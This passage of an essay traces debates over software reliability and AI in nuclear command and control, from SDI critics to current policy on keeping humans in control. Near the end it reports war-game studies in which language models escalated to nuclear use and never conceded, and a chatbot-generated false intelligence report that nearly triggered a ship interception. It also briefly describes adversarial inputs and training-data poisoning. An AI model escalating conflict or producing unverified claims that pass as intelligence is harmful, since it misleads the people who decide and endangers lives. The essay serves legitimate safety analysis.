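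Military software usually became dependable because people fixed it while it was in use. Parnas described programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. SDI's programmers could not work this way, because the first realistic test would be a war that would end before they could correct anything. They also could not know beforehand how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, or which of their own sensors and computers would survive. They therefore could not write a specification they trusted, and proving that the program met an untrustworthy specification would be of little use.

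Parnas did not expect expert systems to help. He found that the rules people give for their own decisions are often inconsistent or incomplete, and that programmers who add a new rule after each failure end up with software nobody can predict. He also asked whether anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. If nobody could, there was no expertise to turn into rules.

The Eastport Study Group, which the Pentagon had commissioned to examine the problem, agreed that software was SDI's greatest difficulty. It recommended a decentralised system in which battle stations would work without tight coordination, so that the failure of one would be less likely to disable the others. Borning answered that each station would still have to do all the jobs of the full system. The stations would also have to share data to track warheads accurately, and the debris and noise from one station's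 hits could confuse another's sensors. Decentralisation might make the software easier to build, but it did not provide a way to test it realistically.

Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, SDI's director, proposed to avoid accidental activation by putting important parts of the system under automatic control only in a crisis. Borning thought a crisis was the worst possible time for an accident. A false alarm that set off only the defences would do less damage than one that launched missiles, but the other side might not be able to tell the difference quickly.

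The dispute soon reached the general public. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky recalls writing about SDI's software for *The Atlantic* in June 1985. He believes his was the first popular article to explain the problem. That autumn he attended a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which four prominent computer scientists argued over whether anyone could meet SDI's computing requirements. *The New York Times* and other newspapers covered it.

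Parnas's case was strongest against the goal Reagan had announced. A country that meant to give up its nuclear deterrent would need extremely high confidence in the defence replacing it. A system meant only to stop some missiles and complicate an enemy's plans could be worth having with much less confidence, although it would still have to avoid firing by mistake. The United States never built the space-based defence, so nobody has tested either side's prediction.

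### The attack on Strategic Computing

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of an electronic discussion group that began in 1981 at a Xerox research centre in California. Three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Lucy Suchman and Brian Smith, who also wrote about proofs, assessed DARPA's plan in an article reprinted in Computers and People (1985). They accepted that artificial intelligence was an important technology, but objected that DARPA was hoping for reliable decisions in situations where perhaps neither people nor machines could make them. Faster weapons had pushed commanders to rely on computers, and DARPA proposed to address the resulting danger by relying on computers more.

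On technical grounds, Ornstein, Smith and Suchman argued that the expert systems of the time had less common sense than a small child. People draw on a vast store of experience without knowing in advance which piece they will need, so nobody can write it all down as rules. Someone giving a friend directions to a house, for example, does not explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre, because the friend can work it out. The three credited human common sense with catching the warning computers' false alarms.

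They quoted a Senate hearing of April 1984 on space-based missile defence to show where overconfidence could lead. When Senator Joseph Biden asked about a mistake by the president, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden told Cooper he did not want him running the programme. The three critics took the remark as evidence that Cooper thought computers could correct human judgement.

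*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, makes the exchange look less revealing. The questions irritated Cooper, who privately doubted that SDI would work. Roland and Shiman also found no evidence for many critics' suspicion that the Strategic Computing program was a cover for SDI, though DARPA's sentence about "almost complete reliance" had given those critics a reason to connect the two.

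Jacky also complained that a once benevolent sponsor of general computer research had become militant. He accused the programme's defenders of bluster and evasion. His political complaint concerns who should direct research and for what purpose, but not whether the software would work.

Stefik (1985) offered a measured defence of the programme in *Strategic Computing at DARPA*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 1985, five months after the journal first published the critics' assessment. He judged the programme ambitious and "basically sound", though perhaps too tightly scheduled and troubled by problems of definition. Both assessments could be right, since a programme can be good research even if its products are unfit for nuclear decisions.

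Some doubts came from inside the defence establishment. In December 1984 a Pentagon advisory panel endorsed DARPA's applications, but two of its members dissented in part. Robert Everett, who had helped to develop SAGE, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed computing power. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the plan favoured the glamorous over the achievable. Their doubts carry particular weight because both had built very large systems and, as Roland and Shiman report, neither wanted to stop the programme.

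### How Strategic Computing ended

DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing, which ended on 30 June 1993. According to Roland and Shiman, few people noticed. By then the programme's managers had largely given up on machine intelligence and turned to building faster computers, work that a larger federal programme took over.

DARPA's work on speech and language met or exceeded its goals, but its work on computer vision fell short, and the agency cancelled both the autonomous vehicle and the pilot's associate. The Navy received two useful expert systems for planning and analysis, and a logistics program called DART helped move American forces in the 1991 Gulf War. According to a review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology, it is misleading to call the whole effort a failure.

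Expert systems nevertheless disappointed the people who had expected most from them. Programmers could build one for a particular job, but Roland and Shiman found that DARPA's contractors never managed to combine the techniques into a general system. The successful programs handled tasks their builders had defined in advance, but DARPA had wanted machines that could handle unforeseen situations, like the four aircraft that split up over the horizon.

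## What changed when systems learned from data

DARPA's planners had treated learning from experience as a future extension of expert systems. It has since become the main way of building artificial intelligence. To build a learned system, engineers collect examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. Engineers therefore skip writing rules, the step that the 1980s dispute was largely about.

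### How training replaces rules

A very small invented radar detector shows how this works. For each group of echoes it measures their strength, *x*, and how many arrive per minute, *y*, both on an arbitrary scale. It combines the two into a score:

*s* = *ax* + *by* + *c*

It then turns the score into a probability that the echoes come from missiles:

*p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The engineers start with arbitrary values for *a*, *b* and *c* and run the detector on recordings they have labelled as missile tests or harmless echoes. Whenever *p* is too low for a missile or too high for a harmless echo, the procedure adjusts the three numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, they might settle at *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = −6. A typical missile, with *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, then scores 2, which gives a probability of 88%. A typical harmless echo, with both measurements at 1, scores −3, which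 gives a probability of 5%.

Now suppose the moon rises, which never happens in the recordings. Its echoes are strong and numerous, with *x* = 5 and *y* = 4. The score is 8 and the probability is 99.97%, higher than for a typical missile. These echoes are unlike any in the recordings, but the formula doesn't measure that difference.

A programmed detector can fail just as badly, as the real one did in 1960, when by Borning's account it also reported near certainty. But engineers can then trace the rules it applied, find that none excludes echoes from beyond a missile's range, and add one. They can't fix the learned detector this way, because the computer did every calculation correctly and no line of code is at fault. An engineer can still work out what happened when the detector has only three numbers, but large models have billions. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*,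 writes that people generally cannot translate such numbers back into rules they understand.

The engineers could still put a hand-written moon filter in front of the model, or add moonrises to the recordings and retrain it. Either change would probably fix this error, but neither would show them which other unfamiliar objects the model classifies as missiles.

### What happened to the old objections

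Smith and Borning had argued that a proof of correctness is only as good as the specification behind it, and machine learning made that problem worse. Designers of a learned detector can specify 99% accuracy on a set of recordings, but they cannot write down exactly what distinguishes a missile's echo from others, which is often why they chose machine learning. Mathematicians can still prove narrower properties, for example that a tiny change in one measurement never triggers an alarm, but without a complete specification they cannot prove that the detector is correct overall. Machine learning might still help with tasks such as telling warheads from decoys, where Parnas saw no expertise to turn into rules. Given labelled recordings of both, a learned system might find a difference that no expert can describe.

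The shortage of experience with nuclear attacks has also become more serious, because engineers now need data to build the system as well as to test it. Programmers can write rules from the physics of missile flight without having seen an attack, but a learned system needs examples, and engineers can only give it data from test launches, space launches and simulations.

The shortage affects the two halves of the always/never standard differently. Suppose a detector gives no false alarms on 10,000 recorded harmless events. By the 3/*n* rule, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. NORAD held about 98 missile display conferences a year in 1979 and 1980, so at that pace the test could not rule out a false alarm every 34 years. There have been no real attacks on which to test for misses, so the rule cannot set a limit on the rate of missed attacks.

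Simulated attacks can fill part of the gap, but a model trained on them would be especially prone to mistaking test data for a real attack. Lin argues that an AI assigned to combine all the warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have classified the false alarm as a real attack, because realistic test data is designed to look like one. Lin's conclusion depends on where the AI gets its data. The radar sites had detected nothing, so a system connected directly to them might have picked up the contradiction.

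Even plentiful data may not match the conditions of use, a problem known as distribution shift. A model trained in peacetime might have to work in a crisis, with damaged sensors and unfamiliar missiles. The mismatch can also be in how common attacks are. Imagine a detector that catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless events. If half the training examples are attacks, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

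0.99/(0.99 + 0.001) ≈ 99.9%

If only one event in a million is an attack once the detector is in service, the probability becomes

(0.99 × 10⁻⁶)/(0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

The screen would still show 99.9%, although about 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false. Engineers could correct the figure if they knew how likely a nuclear attack was, but nobody knows that, and the likelihood changes in a crisis. The problem is old, since designers had not prepared for the moonrise either. It is harder to find in a learned system because nobody can read through the model's assumptions.

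Deception has changed more. The four aircraft that split up over the horizon had fooled a programmed radar, and Parnas worried about decoys, but learned models can be deceived in two ways that had no close equivalent in the 1980s debate. An enemy with a copy of the model, or a similar one, can search automatically for small changes to the input that reverse the output. Researchers have done this to image classifiers since 2013, often with changes too slight for a person to notice. An enemy could also plant misleading examples in the training data, perhaps by flying in a particular pattern for years.

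Retraining a model to fix one fault can introduce another, a worry already familiar from the space shuttle. Unlike an edit to one rule of an expert system, retraining can change every number in the model, so a detector retrained to ignore the moon may become worse at recognising missiles. Engineers have to repeat the old tests because the earlier results came from a different model. They can avoid this by freezing the model, but then they give up the rapid adaptation that DARPA wanted.

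### What is in use and what is only proposed

Governments disclose little about AI in NC3. Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody outside government knew how any country used it there for any specific purpose. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp identify one area of American progress, the cybersecurity of NC3. They say the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. American forces used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran, but that does not show that they use it in NC3.

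Most other nuclear uses under discussion are proposals. Lin lists replacing missile parts just before they fail, planning routes for cruise missiles, combining sensor data to detect an air attack, and suggesting options to commanders. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a 2023 study for the State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues thought it likely that the United States, Russia and China would all explore nuclear applications as they looked for an advantage.

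General Anthony Cotton, the commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with the technology subordinate to people. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes this testimony with approval for its commitment to human authority, but finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. The two statements are consistent only if the tools Cotton had in mind stay outside those systems and procedures.

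### Whether to bar AI or weigh each use

In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Nancy Leveson (2019), a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants designers to prohibit "unassurable technologies like AI", keep critical functions simple, and prefer hardware where it is easier to assure than software. She credits conservative engineering with preventing past false alarms from ending in disaster.

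Leveson argues that a system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is perfectly reliable. She describes a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead and fired. Designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile. The pilot had followed instructions and no component had failed. An excellent test score for a learned component would therefore not convince her that the whole system was safe.

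Leveson objects that nobody can justify the necessary confidence in AI. AI has become far more capable since 2019, but better performance does not remove that objection. Her case is weaker because she does not compare the risk of using AI with the risk of leaving the same task to tired officers or old software.

Lin would make that comparison separately for each use. He considers a use less risky if:

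- mistakes would have minor consequences;
- commercial users are pursuing the same application;
- people have time to review the output;
- there are clear criteria for judging the results;
- operators can isolate the system if it fails;
- they have some way to limit the damage.

Predicting when a truck needs a new part meets nearly all of these conditions, but judging whether an attack is happening meets almost none. Lin and Leveson would therefore probably agree about the most dangerous cases and disagree about many others. Lin also argues that the risk depends on the forces being controlled. A country without vulnerable missile silos would have less reason to launch on warning, so a mistaken AI assessment would be less likely to start a war.

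Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, thinks both the formal nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) system and the systems outside it need attention. An error from an intelligence tool far from NC3 might pass through several other systems and reach the president in an assessment that looks well supported. The president might not know that AI was involved. Shanahan worries most about this false confidence, which a rule covering only launch decisions would not address.

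Strategic Command argues that the software would give leaders more time. If a submarine-launched missile is ten minutes away and software saves two minutes of analysis, leaders could spend those minutes checking the warning, but they could also come under pressure to use them to launch. How much the software helps with the "never" half of the standard therefore depends as much on procedure as on the software itself.

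Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought opportunities and risks. In June 2026, they saw modest progress on commitments to human control, including one by China that they had called for, but thought much remained to be done.

Some strategists see an advantage in removing people from the decision to launch. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand", a system like Perimeter, to deter an attack on its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a state could use automation to support aggression as well as deterrence. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, because the leader can always back down. Automation could make the threat more believable by removing that option.

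They tested the idea in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened Britain and other NATO countries with nuclear attack if they intervened. When the threat was automated, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down. But they were reacting to a hypothetical story. Real leaders would have to decide whether the automation was genuine, and would probably struggle to if Lin is right that outsiders cannot verify what a computer is running. Still, if the effect is real, it gives governments a reason to weaken "never" deliberately, since the threat works only if nobody can stop the launch.

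### From a reliable machine to a human in the loop

Critics in the 1980s asked whether anyone could make the software reliable enough. Governments now mostly promise to keep a human in the loop, a promise they can make without establishing whether the software is reliable enough.

In a 2022 working paper submitted to the United Nations, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. American policy uses almost the same language and refers explicitly to a human "in the loop". In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is not binding, and it is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers the decision but not the information on which leaders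 base it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 seven of the nine nuclear states, all except Israel and North Korea, had made some commitment to human control.

The United States thus promises to keep humans in control while pushing for faster machine support. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first", which includes using AI for battle management and decision support. The strategy covers the whole military, so it does not show that the Pentagon has given AI a role in nuclear decisions.

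The main objection to relying on a human in the loop is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that processes the satellite and radar data and gives the president a confident recommendation. The president is the human in the loop, but has no other information to judge it by. Herbert York had the same worry about a "preprogrammed President" in the launch-on-warning debate, though he blamed the lack of time.

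Suppose a warning system produces a convincing false alarm once in ten years. If officers reject 99 out of 100 such alarms, one gets past them every 1,000 years. If stress and trust in the machine lead them to reject only half, one gets past them every 20 years, even though a human is in the loop in both cases. The officers of June 1980 did well partly because they could check direct sensor readings. If a learned system filtered those readings too, the officers would lose their independent check.

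### Language models in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London examined what might happen if large language models, the machine-learning systems behind chatbots, made the decisions themselves. In his *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

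In 95% of the games both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts and demonstrations as well as threats, so this figure is not a rate of nuclear use. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated severe moves by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

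GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A model that looks cautious in one test may therefore behave very differently under time pressure, which is a form of distribution shift. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of each scenario. The sample is also small, and the instructions described one side's leadership as tolerant of risk.

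Jensen and colleagues used a simpler format with far more trials. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. No model chose actual use more than 1.9% of the time.

Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, which explains part of the gap. A 1.9% chance on each turn would give a chance of about 26% over 16 turns (1 − 0.981¹⁶). The rest may come from having an active opponent, the scenarios or the choice of models. Together, the two studies show how strongly the results depend on the set-up, but neither predicts what a government would do with AI advice.

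The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the questions. Some of this variation comes from a randomness setting that an operator could turn down. Still, an adviser who asked only once could mistake a chance answer for a settled recommendation.

### The Chinese ship

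In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed on 18 September that the report was false, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out the sequence as CNN's sources described it:

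1. A special operations analyst gave a chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air, and two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board.
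5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. A Pentagon official quoted in Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) would not discuss the case but said the department was committed to rigorously verifying intelligence.

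CNN's account resembles the indirect route Shanahan had described a year earlier, in which an error outside the nuclear system affects a decision with possible nuclear consequences. Nothing in the account involves NC3 or a nuclear launch. People were in the loop throughout, yet the error got as far as an operation before anyone caught it. The report's familiar format apparently made the chatbot's mistake look like ordinary intelligence work, much as NORAD's corrupted filler messages looked like attack reports in 1980.

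Shanahan wants governments to trace how AI in conventional and intelligence systems could influence nuclear decisions, and to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In the defence act for 2022, Congress ordered a narrower inquiry, an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons and NC3, often called the "failsafe" review. A review with that scope would not have covered the analyst's chatbot. According to Schuler, CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies still had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.
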